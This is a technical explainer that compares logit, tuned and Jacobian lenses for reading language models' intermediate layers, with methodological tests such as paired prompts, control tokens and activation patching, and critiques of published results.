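For each layer, the tuned lens has a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

Training leaves the model's own weights alone and goes as follows:

1. The model reads a batch of text, and the code stores the hidden state $h_\ell$ and the final output distribution $p$ at every position.
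2. The map starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity and $b_\ell$ as zero, so its first readings are the logit lens's.
3. The lens turns each $h_\ell$ into a distribution $q$, and gradient descent adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to lower $D(p \,\|\, q)$.

The maps are large. In Pythia 12B, whose hidden states have 5,120 coordinates, each layer's matrix has about 26 million parameters. The matrices for all 36 layers have about 940 million, or 8% of the model's own parameter count.

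A lens is trained to match the model's whole output distribution, not to predict the word that comes next in the text. If the model gives "million" a probability of 0.8 where the text has "billion", the lens is trained to give "million" 0.8 too. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which uses tuned lenses to study sycophancy, describes this as a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. According to the paper, training on this target keeps the lens from learning irrelevant information.

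That is partly right, because training a lens to match the model's output doesn't reward it for learning facts that the output doesn't reflect. Datta and colleagues instead trained classifiers on correct letter counts, and these recovered the right count even when the model's answer was wrong. A tuned lens would probably lean towards the wrong answer in those cases.

### What an affine map can add by itself

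The target doesn't stop the map from reaching the model's answer in fewer steps than the model takes. Suppose a middle layer of a model answering the Dallas question has encoded that the question asks for a capital and that it concerns Texas, but hasn't yet combined the two. A map trained on enough text could learn to add 3 to the logit of every capital when the first feature is present, and 3 to the logit of every Texan word when the second is. "Austin" gets both and reaches 6, while "Sacramento" and "Houston" stay at 3, so the lens favours "Austin" over either by about 20 to 1. The map has then combined the two features, which the model may not do until several layers later.

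In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report readings of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. One prompt needed an intermediate step, "Mars", before the answer "red". The tuned lens's top token was "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" appeared lower in the list in some layers. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and then "red", but before 58% of the way through it gave fragments such as "vah".

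It is safer to read the tuned lens result at 38% depth as showing only that an affine map can predict the answer from the state there. Someone who had only the tuned lens might conclude that the model has already computed the answer by that depth and uses the remaining layers for something else.

A map can also rely on information that the model ignores. Suppose the later layers compute the logit of "Paris" from coordinate 1 alone, and coordinate 2 equals coordinate 1 throughout the training text. A map that gives each coordinate a weight of 0.5 fits as well as one that gives the first a weight of 1. If an experimenter sets coordinate 1 to zero, the model loses all its evidence for "Paris", but the lens keeps the half it reads from coordinate 2. Checking that the lens matches the model's output on ordinary text can't rule this out, so the tuned lens also needs causal tests.

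The developers of the tuned lens came across a further way in which it adds structure when they decoded a small Pythia model's weights instead of its hidden states. They took vectors from the weight matrices, listed the top tokens for each, and used a separate word-embedding model to score how similar the tokens in a list were. They then repeated this with shuffled weights. For one set of attention vectors, the scores were:

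| | Real weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.116 | 0.070 |
| Tuned lens | 0.167 | 0.116 |

Shuffled weights look as coherent through the tuned lens as real weights do through the logit lens, so a readable list of words from a tuned lens is weak evidence without a shuffled-weight control. The developers report that the gap between real and shuffled weights is consistently larger with the tuned lens, but their figures show this for only five of the eight kinds of vector they tested.

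### Maps that haven't finished training

A map that has had little training mostly reproduces the logit lens's faults, which a reader can easily blame on the model. Riccio and Maturo note that a later version of the tuned lens paper describes the released maps as severely undertrained. This affects more than their own study, because anyone who used those maps may have published KL curves that are too high, particularly at layers where the identity is a poor starting point.

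The choice of optimiser may matter. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* otherwise follows the original procedure but trains its maps with Muon, which orthogonalises each update to a matrix. The gradient for a large matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. An ordinary gradient step moves the matrix mainly along the strong directions, whereas Muon moves it by a similar amount along all of them. Hidden states with outlier dimensions are likely to produce very uneven gradients, so a map trained without Muon could fit the outliers quickly and leave most other directions close to the identity. Muon doesn't change the training target, so it can bring a map closer to the best affine fit but can't make that fit more faithful to how the model computes its answer.

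Anyone training a lens can check for undertraining by doubling the number of steps and measuring the KL divergence on held-out text. If it falls by another bit, the first curve reflected undertraining as well as the model. A guess based only on word frequency provides a useful baseline, because a well-trained map should come close to it even if the layer has no useful information about the text. A curve far above that baseline in the early layers suggests that the map needs more training. Two studies of the same model with different maps are using different lenses, so a paper should report which maps it used and how long they were trained.

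### Do early layers guess common words?

In Gupta and colleagues' results for Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's top tokens in the early layers are mostly very common ones, while the logit lens's are mostly rarer ones. The tuned lens's results suggest that the model begins with a statistical guess and refines it. If the logit lens were right, the model would begin with rare words, which would be a strange way to predict text.

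A result from Gurnee and colleagues helps to explain the disagreement. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens and the linear part of the tuned lens assign each token nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the two lenses' readings disagree completely. When the researchers removed the tuned lens's bias $b_\ell$, the KL divergence between the readings fell almost to zero. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage at these layers therefore came from a vector that is the same for every text.

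If Pythia behaves similarly, the common words come from $b_\ell$, which would mostly encode token frequency, so they wouldn't be evidence that the first layer predicts "the". The logit lens's rare words would be no better evidence of what the layer predicts, because that lens leaves out the constant that later layers add.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input in these layers. Apart from the difference between the models, this conclusion calls for some caution because the linear part of every map normally starts as the identity matrix. If it is still close to the identity, that could also mean training stopped too early. Training for longer would distinguish between these explanations. If the linear part moves away from the identity and the divergence keeps falling, the early layers contain more usable information than the first map recovered.

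One can test the Pythia result by decoding each early layer three times: with the full tuned lens, with $b_\ell$ removed, and with the layer's average hidden state in place of the real one. The third reading contains nothing specific to the text. If its top tokens are the same common words, those words are not evidence of how the layer processed the passage. Any change from that baseline is more likely to reflect the layer's contribution.

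### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens doesn't learn from the model's outputs. It starts from a question about cause and effect: if the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changed slightly, how would the last hidden state change, at that position and at later ones? To first order, the answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and prompts:

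$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then read a hidden state with the usual readout:

$$\text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity. The standard version uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. Computing $J_\ell$ takes one backward pass per hidden-state coordinate for each sequence, and each pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer.

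The average is meant to separate what the model is disposed to output in general from what it is about to output in one context. Suppose a small step along the "Texas" direction raises the logit of "Texas" by 1 in every context, and raises the logit of "Austin" by 4 only in the one context in ten that asks for a capital. The average effects are 1 for "Texas" and 0.4 for "Austin", so the lens decodes that direction as "Texas", even on the Dallas question, where the effect on "Austin" is four times as large. This makes the lens good at identifying intermediate steps but poor at predicting the next token.

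The formula also leaves out any constant that later layers add. If they turn a coordinate $x$ into $2x + 5$, the derivative is 2, so the Jacobian lens gives $2x$ and drops the 5. It can still correct for a change of directions between layers, while the tuned lens can learn both that change and the constant. If the later layers compute something strongly nonlinear, such as $x^2$ for values of $x$ spread evenly around zero, the average derivative is zero and the Jacobian lens shows nothing.

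The method's formula measures effects on the last hidden state, but according to an appendix, the lens used for Sonnet 4.5 measures effects on the state one layer earlier. Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last layer sometimes added noisy artefacts. A lens built this way doesn't account for the last layer's computation, so its reading just before that layer may not match the model's output. Anyone reproducing the results should check which target the code uses.

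### Finding known intermediate steps

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts, where each prompt requires an intermediate concept they knew in advance. The concept had to be a single token that was not in the prompt and was not the predicted output. A lens recovered the concept at $k$ if the concept was among its top $k$ tokens in at least one layer at a chosen position. They combined the recovery rates for a range of $k$ into a score that reaches 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

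The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step questions and word associations, and by a wide margin on multilingual prompts, the order of arithmetic operations, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. This makes sense because it is trained to predict the next token, which at the chosen position was a full stop in one set and a line break in the other.

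The score counts only hits, and a hit can come at any layer, so a lens whose top tokens vary more from layer to layer has more chances to include the right word by luck. Zahedi and colleagues' test on Gemma-3-4B-it is useful here because it included wrong states as controls. In that test too, the Jacobian lens found the right state many layers before the logit lens. *JLence* found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-7B, though on only one prompt. Independent evidence from open models supports the claim that the Jacobian lens can find such concepts earlier.

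Gurnee and colleagues also edited hidden states along each lens's directions. On the multi-step questions, removing the intermediate concept's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured in KL divergence, with the Jacobian lens as with the other two. Some of this advantage is expected, since the Jacobian lens's directions are chosen for their effect on outputs. They also replaced one intermediate concept with another, and at all three model sizes tested, the model switched to the answer the new concept implied more often with Jacobian directions. This result is more convincing, because merely making the original concept more or less likely as an output wouldn't produce the new concept's answer.

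The comparison of the three lenses in Sonnet 4.5 also shows where they part ways:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | noise | a guess mostly set by its bias | noise |
| 38–58% | mostly noise | the expected output | intermediate concepts begin to appear |
| 62–92% | intermediate concepts | the expected output | intermediate concepts |
| Last few layers | the next token | the next token | the next token |

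In the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens is no more legible than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that an average derivative across most of the network can't capture. They also describe the logit lens as very useful in practice and say it can find much of the same content, though less reliably in earlier layers. Running the logit lens first is sensible on an unfamiliar model.

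### The failed replication on GPT-2

The beginner's forum post that measured GPT-2's frequency bias was mainly a test of the Jacobian lens, which did worse than the logit lens. For 60 prompts, the post recorded where each lens ranked the token that the model predicted next. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens had the better median rank at all 11 layers tested. In the early layers its median rank was never worse than 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens was better at 22 of 23 layers by the post's count. The exception is doubtful, because the post gives ranks of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens at that layer, which would make the logit lens slightly better there too.

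A coding error in the derivatives is an unlikely explanation. In the post, they matched the effect of actually perturbing the network to within a relative error of one in a million, in 64-bit precision. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but a second with 150 gave almost the same result.

The choice of metric explains part of the loss. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Sonnet 4.5 and found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token distribution, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They call this a feature, because they didn't design the lens to anticipate the output. A poor rank for the next token is therefore expected from their results and doesn't contradict their claim about intermediate concepts.

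The post's second test is harder to dismiss. It measured how well each lens predicted the next five tokens of the text from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which is relevant to the Jacobian lens because that lens averages over effects on later positions. The Jacobian lens's surprisal was 8 to 9 nats higher than the logit lens's at every distance. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a surprisal of 10.8 nats, so the Jacobian lens could have beaten it only if the logit lens's surprisal was below about 2.8. GPT-2 small's average loss on web text is about 3.0 even for the next token. The Jacobian lens was therefore almost certainly worse than a uniform guess, so it gave high probability to the wrong tokens.

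Still, a model's disposition to mention Texas at some point doesn't predict which of the next five tokens will be "Texas", and most of those tokens will be words such as "of" and "the". Failing this test shows that the fitted lens was badly calibrated on GPT-2, but not whether it can find an intermediate concept.

In the same post, leaving out the first few positions of each sequence when averaging the Jacobians greatly improved the results. The average of the median ranks in early layers fell from 8,320 with no positions left out to 1,937 with 16 left out and 408 with 32 left out. The logit lens still did better at every layer, but a twentyfold improvement suggests that part of the problem was a few unusual positions dominating the average Jacobians. Gurnee and colleagues also tried leaving out early positions and saw no meaningful benefit, so the default that works for Sonnet 4.5 may be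 a poor choice for GPT-2.

Removing the bias of GPT-2's final norm from the readings supports the same conclusion. The Jacobian lens's median rank at layer 0 worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, out of 50,257 tokens. A lens that extracted no information should rank the right token at around 25,000, as a random ordering would, so something was pushing the readings away from the tokens the model predicts.

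Another forum writer, also working with GPT-2 medium, found that the strongest directions in $J_\ell$ were amplified about ten times as much as the part of the state that passes through unchanged. The proposed remedy was to add a multiple of the identity:

$$J_\ell + \lambda I$$

This improved next-token agreement at every layer tested as $\lambda$ grew. But a very large $\lambda$ turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens, so the score was guaranteed to approach the logit lens's. The informative result is from layer 12, where the mixture scored higher than the logit lens (0.294 against 0.275). Parts of that study used only 32 samples, so a difference this small needs repeating.

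The beginner's post also shows how easily a rank metric can favour the worse lens. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this Jacobian lens produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. A lens that always predicts common tokens can have a good median rank without using the hidden state. Counting the distinct top tokens reveals this problem, as does comparing each lens with a fixed list of tokens ordered by frequency.

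The post's figures don't support its suggestion that the Jacobian lens's disadvantage grows with model size. At the five distances, the gap was between 5.0 and 7.3 nats in GPT-2 medium, smaller than the 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small. The difference between the nearest token and the more distant ones was larger in GPT-2 medium, but two models are too few to establish a trend in any case.

A fairer replication would use prompts with a known intermediate concept, include control words, and leave out the early positions. GPT-2 small may answer too few two-step questions correctly to provide such prompts, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have the structure they describe. For now, the GPT-2 results are good evidence that the default recipe fails on GPT-2 small, but very little evidence about larger models.

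### When the output is what matters

The tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead does no harm in tasks that need a prediction of the output. Its developers used it to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input and meant to take control of the model. They recorded how Pythia 12B's readings for each possible answer changed from layer to layer on ordinary multiple-choice questions, then used a standard outlier detector to flag unusual sequences of readings. They scored the detector by how often it rated an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance.

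On QNLI, a question-answering task, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.68 with the logit lens. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it scored 0.81 and 0.80. A baseline that used hidden states from the middle layer without decoding them also scored 1.00 on QNLI, but only 0.57 on ARC-Challenge, the one task where the tuned lens beat it. The detector did better with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, but on most tasks the baseline did at least as well without a lens.

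The developers also counted how many layers the model needs before its top answer stops changing, and compared this with how late in training the model settled on that answer. The two should rise together if some questions are simply harder. Their correlation was positive for the tuned lens in all 11 tasks with reported results, but negative for the logit lens in two of them. In one of those two, a task about duplicate questions, the logit lens gave −0.340 and the tuned lens 0.585. The logit lens had the higher correlation in three other tasks, so the tuned lens is a better default for estimating difficulty but worth checking on the task at hand.

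### Matching the lens to the claim

The time and data needed to train a lens will seldom decide whether to use one. The tuned lens's developers could train a full set of maps in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The forum writer who tested the mixture with the identity computed a Jacobian lens for GPT-2 medium from 100 prompts in 40 minutes on a single GPU. On Sonnet 4.5, a Jacobian lens computed from as few as ten prompts beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

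The claim decides it:

| Claim about layer $\ell$ | Lens | What the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output matrix can decode this word here | Logit | a matching readout at the last layer |
| An affine map can predict the model's output from here | Tuned | fully trained maps and a comparison with the average hidden state |
| The state contains a concept that the model is disposed to mention | Jacobian | control words and a check that a few positions don't dominate the average |
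| The model uses this concept to reach its answer | none by itself | an intervention on the model |

For a claim about when an answer forms, it helps to run both the logit lens and the tuned lens and report the layer where each first ranks the answer top. Suppose the tuned lens first ranks "Austin" top at layer 12 and the logit lens does so at layer 25. The answer is then predictable from layer 12 and decodable by the model's own output matrix from layer 25. The model could have computed it anywhere between those layers, or before layer 12 in a form that neither lens can decode. If the Jacobian lens shows "Texas" at layer 18 while the tuned lens already shows "Austin", the tuned lens may have skipped an intermediate step, and editing the "Texas" representation at that layer is the obvious next experiment.

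## Testing whether a reading reflects the model

A word at the top of a middle layer's reading may come from the model, the lens, the prompt or the choice of words to track. The table lists five tests that help to tell these sources apart, roughly in order of the effort they take. All five assume that the lens matches the model's output at the last layer and that the reading beats the baselines from word frequency and an untrained network.

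| Test | Can expose | Can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts, same lens | a constant preference for some tokens | lens errors that differ between the prompts |
| Unrelated target tokens | a change that affects all tokens alike | a preference for the tracked words themselves |
| A second lens | drift between layers, a missing constant | errors that both lenses share |
| A second architecture | effects of one model's norms, embeddings or outlier dimensions | flaws in the task, the scoring or the lens |
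| Intervention on the hidden state | readable words that the model doesn't use | whether the state holds an answer or the ingredients for one |

### Paired prompts

When two prompts differ in one respect, subtracting one reading from the other removes any constant the lens adds to a word's logit, as in the earlier comparison of Dallas with a Californian city.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) relies on this argument. The experiment prompts Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers numbered 0 to 15, to label short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". Eight labelled examples come before each description. In balanced prompts the examples include both labels, while in misleading prompts all eight are labelled "cat". Every description scored is of a dog, and a reading counts as correct if "dog" has a higher probability than "cat".

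At layers 9 to 11, the logit lens was correct about 100% of the time for both kinds of prompt. Its accuracy then fell to 0% by layer 14 with misleading labels and ended at 49% with balanced labels. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer in its middle layers regardless of the labels, and that the upper layers override it. Liu acknowledges that the lens can be poorly calibrated, but argues that the comparison "controls for any systematic bias" because both conditions use the same lens and target word.

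That argument covers differences between the conditions, but the conclusion depends on a level, the 100% accuracy in both. Since every scored item is a dog, a lens that simply preferred "dog" at layers 9 to 11 would also score 100% in both. An invented example shows how far this could go. The numbers are the lead of "dog" over "cat" in logits:

| | Balanced prompts | Misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|
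| Lead without any lens bias, at both layers | +1 for half the items, −1 for the rest | −2 for every item |
| Middle layer, where the lens adds 3 to "dog" | +4 or +2, so 100% correct | +1, so 100% correct |
| Late layer, where the lens adds nothing | +1 or −1, so 50% correct | −2, so 0% correct |

The underlying leads never change, yet the accuracies closely match the reported ones. Pairing removes the bias from the average leads, which differ by 2 at both layers. It doesn't remove the bias from accuracy, where the difference grows from 0 to 50 percentage points, because accuracy depends only on whether each lead is positive or negative.

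The balanced prompts make this explanation more plausible. Accuracy halves there too, although the labels aren't misleading, so the override account doesn't by itself explain why the upper layers would discard so many right answers. A fading preference for "dog" would explain both falls.

Applying the lens to descriptions of cats under balanced labels would help to decide between the two explanations. If the lens is biased towards "dog", its accuracy on cats at layers 9 to 11 should be close to zero. If the state encodes the right answer, accuracy should be high for both animals. Liu reversed the misleading prompts, giving Pythia models eight "dog" labels and then a description of a cat. Accuracy was 0% at three model sizes and 10% at the fourth, but this measured the models' final answers, so it doesn't test the lens.

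One can also calibrate the readings by setting the threshold at the median lead. With equal numbers of both classes, half the readings then count as "dog" whatever constant the lens adds. Belrose and colleagues used median-calibrated accuracy when they gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts with incorrect examples. Under the tuned lens, calibrated accuracy peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. Because a similar pattern remains after calibration in other models on a different task, the override account is plausible, although the Llama readings alone don't establish it.

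Pairing also fails if the bias differs between prompts. When a constant is added to the hidden state, the norm divides it by each prompt's scale. If the constant adds 2 to a logit in one prompt, it adds only 1 in a prompt whose scale is twice as large, and subtracting one logit from the other leaves an error of 1. Drift can cause larger errors, because a lens that reads the wrong directions makes mistakes that depend on the whole hidden state.

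### Unrelated target tokens

Tracking extra words takes almost no extra computation, because the lens already computes a logit for every token. Chlenski and colleagues used this to check a comparison between models. They measured the gap between the logits of the two possible answers to a yes-or-no question, and tested how well the gap in one model predicted the gap in another, for ten pairs of open models. Agreement was low in the early layers and began to rise about halfway through.

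Agreement could have risen with depth because the models' hidden states become more alike in general, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 256 contrasts between random words, such as "fun" and "new". Agreement on these contrasts fell with depth, which suggests that the rise is specific to the task.

Random words are a lenient control for a claim about a particular answer. A lens might favour all city names, and comparing the answer with a random word such as "fun" wouldn't reveal this. The control should belong to the same category as the answer, be about as common, and appear in the prompt only if the answer does. Zahedi and colleagues met most of these requirements in their Dallas experiment by using wrong states from other questions as controls.

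### A second lens

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a second lens to check whether Pythia models settle on rare words later than on common ones. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, and the bands have matching word lengths.

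With the logit lens, rare words converged later in all five models. To find out whether misaligned coordinates caused this, the researchers trained new tuned lenses and measured the delay again. The paper gives it as a share of the model's depth, which corresponds to these numbers of layers:

| Model | Delay with the logit lens | Delay with the tuned lens | Ratio of tuned to logit |
|---|---|---|---|
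| Pythia 70M | 0.5 of 6 layers | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.9 of 12 | 0.7 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 410M | 3.6 of 24 | 3.6 | 1.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.8 of 16 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6.6 of 24 | 5.0 | 0.76 |

The delay persists in every model, though in the two smallest it is less than one layer. An affine map can correct for a missing constant and for many changes of coordinates, so these problems are less likely to explain the result. However, the maps were trained for only 500 steps on random token sequences, and Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch between training and test sequences may affect calibration. Random sequences rarely repeat, so training would have included few of the confident copied answers that the test measures.

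Agreement between the two lenses is weaker evidence than it looks because they share most of their parts. Ignoring the scale and any bias in the norm, and writing $u_t$ for token $t$'s effective output vector, the two logits are

$$u_t \cdot h_\ell \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_t \cdot (A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The logit lens and the tuned lens can share errors because they use the same hidden state and the same output vector. If the code records the wrong layer, both lenses read the wrong layer. If the prompt contains the answer, both can pick up a copy of it. Any oddity in how the unembedding matrix scores rare words also affects both. A tuned lens normally starts as the logit lens, so a poorly trained one will agree with it almost automatically.

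Suppose an answer is equally likely to be present or absent at some layer. Each lens always reports the answer when it is present, and also reports it 20% of the time when it is absent. A positive reading from one lens raises the probability that the answer is present from 50% to 83%. A second lens's positive reading would raise it to 96% if the lenses made their errors independently. If they always made the same errors, it would stay at 83%.

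Agreement between the two lenses is stronger evidence if they tend to err in opposite directions. In early layers of Pythia 6.9B, the logit lens gives common tokens too little probability, while the tuned lens mostly ranks them first. The logit lens's error should make common words converge later. If the tuned lens favours common words too much, rare words should converge later. Since rare words converge later under both lenses, neither error can explain both results. However, these tendencies were observed in a larger model reading ordinary text and may not hold for random words.

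Disagreement between the logit lens and the tuned lens also needs careful interpretation. The logit lens's top tokens in early layers are mostly uncommon. Gupta and colleagues think this is most likely just because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the thousand most common. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a random choice would fall outside the top thousand 98% of the time. To check whether training caused the tuned lens to favour common tokens, they trained custom maps while changing how often those tokens contributed to the updates. This is a more targeted test than switching to the logit lens, which changes several things at once.

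Chlenski and colleagues used the tuned lens to check their comparison of models, and the result was essentially unchanged. However, the logit lens and the tuned lens both end by comparing the output vectors of the same two answer words, so a problem with those vectors would affect both. Other comparisons between the two lenses have the same limitation.

A more independent lens would learn its own output matrix. Belrose and colleagues found that this took considerably more training and larger batches than learning a map, and often gave worse predictions. When there are only a few possible answers, an ordinary classifier, like those Datta and colleagues used for letter counting, is easier to train and doesn't use the unembedding matrix. But a classifier can learn to compute the answer itself, so it needs a control task, such as predicting labels assigned at random.

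### A second architecture

Liu reports the same rise and fall in Pythia-1B, which uses LayerNorm and untied embeddings. Llama-3.2-1B uses RMSNorm and tied embeddings, so neither the type of normalisation nor the tying of embeddings can fully explain the pattern. The two curves match more in shape than in timing, because the fall is gradual in Pythia but happens only in the last four or five layers in Llama. If both models are scored only on dogs, the replication also can't rule out a preference for "dog".

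The five Pythia models in the rare-word study share a tokenizer, training data and most of their design, so an artefact of any of these could appear in all five. Testing a model from another family would usually be more informative than testing a sixth Pythia.

### Activation patching

Unlike the tests so far, activation patching changes the model's computation. It uses three runs. The model processes one prompt while the code stores its activations, and then processes a second prompt that should give a different output. In the third run, the code replaces some of one prompt's activations with those from the other and lets the remaining layers continue. If activations from the run with the right answer restore that answer in the other run, they are sufficient in that context. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the original activations were necessary.

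Liu took the attention outputs at the last token of a balanced prompt and inserted them at the same layers of a misleading prompt about the same animal. The measure of success was how much of the lost probability for "dog" returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{misleading}}}{P_{\text{balanced}} - P_{\text{misleading}}}$$

In Llama-3.2-1B, patching layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 recovered 89.2% of the gap (n = 200). For example, if misleading labels had reduced the probability of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.01, a recovery of 89.2% would raise it to about 0.45. The figure is not the percentage of items the model answered correctly.

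The result doesn't depend on a lens, and it is good evidence that the labels influence the answer through attention in these layers. It is much weaker evidence that the misled run had already computed "dog" by layer 11, because the inserted activations come from the balanced prompt and may supply the answer themselves.

The effects of patching different layers also fit poorly with a purely late override. Patching layers 9, 14 and 15 recovered only 41.9%, and adding layers 7 and 10 raised recovery to 89.2%. More than half of the recovery therefore depended on adding two layers that come before the lens readings fall, so the labels probably affect the computation earlier than the lens's accuracy suggests.

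Five layers are almost a third of this model, so it would help to know how well other sets of five do. Liu compared sets of three layers in Pythia-1B by patching all 560 combinations. The average recovery was 18%, and the chosen combination ranked second, which shows that the choice wasn't arbitrary.

Patching results also depend on what replaces the original activations, so a single score can reflect the replacement as well as the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues restored one set of connections in a stripped-down Pythia 410M. This raised copying accuracy by 45 percentage points when the disabled connections carried activations from a corrupted prompt, but by only 0.1 points when they carried zeros.

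A related experiment in the same paper is better suited to testing claims about when an answer becomes available. The researchers copied the entire hidden state at the last position from one word-copying prompt to another with a different target, then checked whether the output switched to the first prompt's target. It never switched when they copied the state at layers 0 to 2. At the best layer, it switched 92% to 98% of the time in the four larger models, and most of the increase occurred over a span of two to seven layers. Comparing the layers at which rare and common words reach a given switch rate, such as 50%, would test the reported delay without a lens.

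### Whether the lens relies on the same features as the model

Belrose and colleagues developed a method called causal basis extraction to look for features that a tuned lens relies on but the model ignores. To remove a direction $v$ from a hidden state, they replace the state's component along $v$ with its average value in the dataset. If $f$ is the lens and $r(h, v)$ is the edited state, the direction's influence on the lens is

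$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

An optimiser finds the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then remove each direction from the model's own hidden states and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model, so there was no sign at this layer that the lens relies on features the model doesn't use.

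The figure comes from a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, where the lens and the model have become more similar. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects. For example, influences of 1, 2 and 3 on the lens would correlate perfectly with influences of 1, 2 and 300 on the model. Some directions may influence both only because hidden states vary most along them. Running the same test on the directions of greatest variance could check this.

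The model was also somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Removing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. A lens can therefore rely on features that matter to the model and still miss others that the model uses.

Even if a direction matters to both, removing it could push the lens towards "Austin" and the model towards "Houston". Stimulus-response alignment tests for this. The researchers take the ten most influential directions at a layer and replace that part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from another text. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response is the change in the model's. If $s_v$ and $r_v$ are these changes for token $v$, each with its weighted average subtracted, the alignment is

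$$\frac{\sum_v w_v s_v r_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v s_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v w_v r_v^2}}$$

The weights $w_v$ are the model's output probabilities before the edit, so low-probability tokens contribute little. Suppose three equally weighted tokens change by +1, 0 and −1 under the lens. If they change by +2, 0 and −2 in the model's output, the alignment is 1, because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the changes. If they change by +1, −1 and 0, the alignment is 0.5, and if they change by −1, 0 and +1, it is −1.

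In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. The rise with depth is unsurprising, since fewer layers remain between the lens and the output. The comparison between lenses is not entirely direct, because each lens had its own ten directions and therefore its own edits. Applying the same edits to both would be a fairer test.

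These methods measure how well a lens tracks the model on average. Showing that a particular word in a particular reading affects the answer still requires an edit on that prompt.

### Patchscopes

Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024 as a general framework for decoding hidden states with a language model. A researcher copies a hidden state from one prompt into a second prompt designed to put its content into words. The second prompt might show a pattern of repeated words, such as "cat: cat, river: river, x:", and the copied state replaces the one at "x". The remaining layers run as usual, and the word the model produces is the reading.

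If the state comes from layer 6 and goes back in at layer 6, the layers above receive it in roughly their usual coordinates, so the method needs no trained map to correct for drift. The logit lens corresponds to inserting the state after the last layer, where only the final norm and the unembedding matrix remain.

The drawback is that the remaining layers can compute something the inserted state didn't contain. If the state represents "capital" and "Texas" separately, those layers might combine the two and produce "Austin". Some words can also come from the second prompt itself. Running that prompt with no inserted state, with an average state and with a state from an unrelated question shows which words appear regardless of the state being tested.

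Patchscopes could also test the override account more directly, by inserting the layer 11 state from a prompt with eight "cat" labels into a prompt without them. If the model then produced "dog" for dogs and "cat" for cats, that would be evidence that the state had distinguished the animals before the alleged override.

### An audit of "the model knows the answer by layer 6 of 12"

A study might give a 12-layer model 200 prompts about capitals, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and find that the logit lens at layer 6 has the right capital in its top five for 80% of them. It might then conclude that the model knows the answer by that layer. "Knows" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that, after layer 6, the hidden state at the last position contains the answer in a form that later layers use.

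The paired prompt replaces Dallas with Fresno, so the right answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. Suppose the lens puts "Austin" 3 logits ahead of "Sacramento" for Dallas and still 2 ahead for Fresno. If the two cities provide equally strong evidence in opposite directions, the lens has a constant bias of 2.5 logits towards "Austin", and the prompt shifts the gap by only 0.5. This counts against the claim, because the lens ranks "Austin" above "Sacramento" for both cities.

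The study should use capitals from other questions as the unrelated tokens. If these appear in the top five 60% of the time, most of the 80% could reflect a state that represents only that the answer is a capital. A rate of 5% would rule out that explanation.

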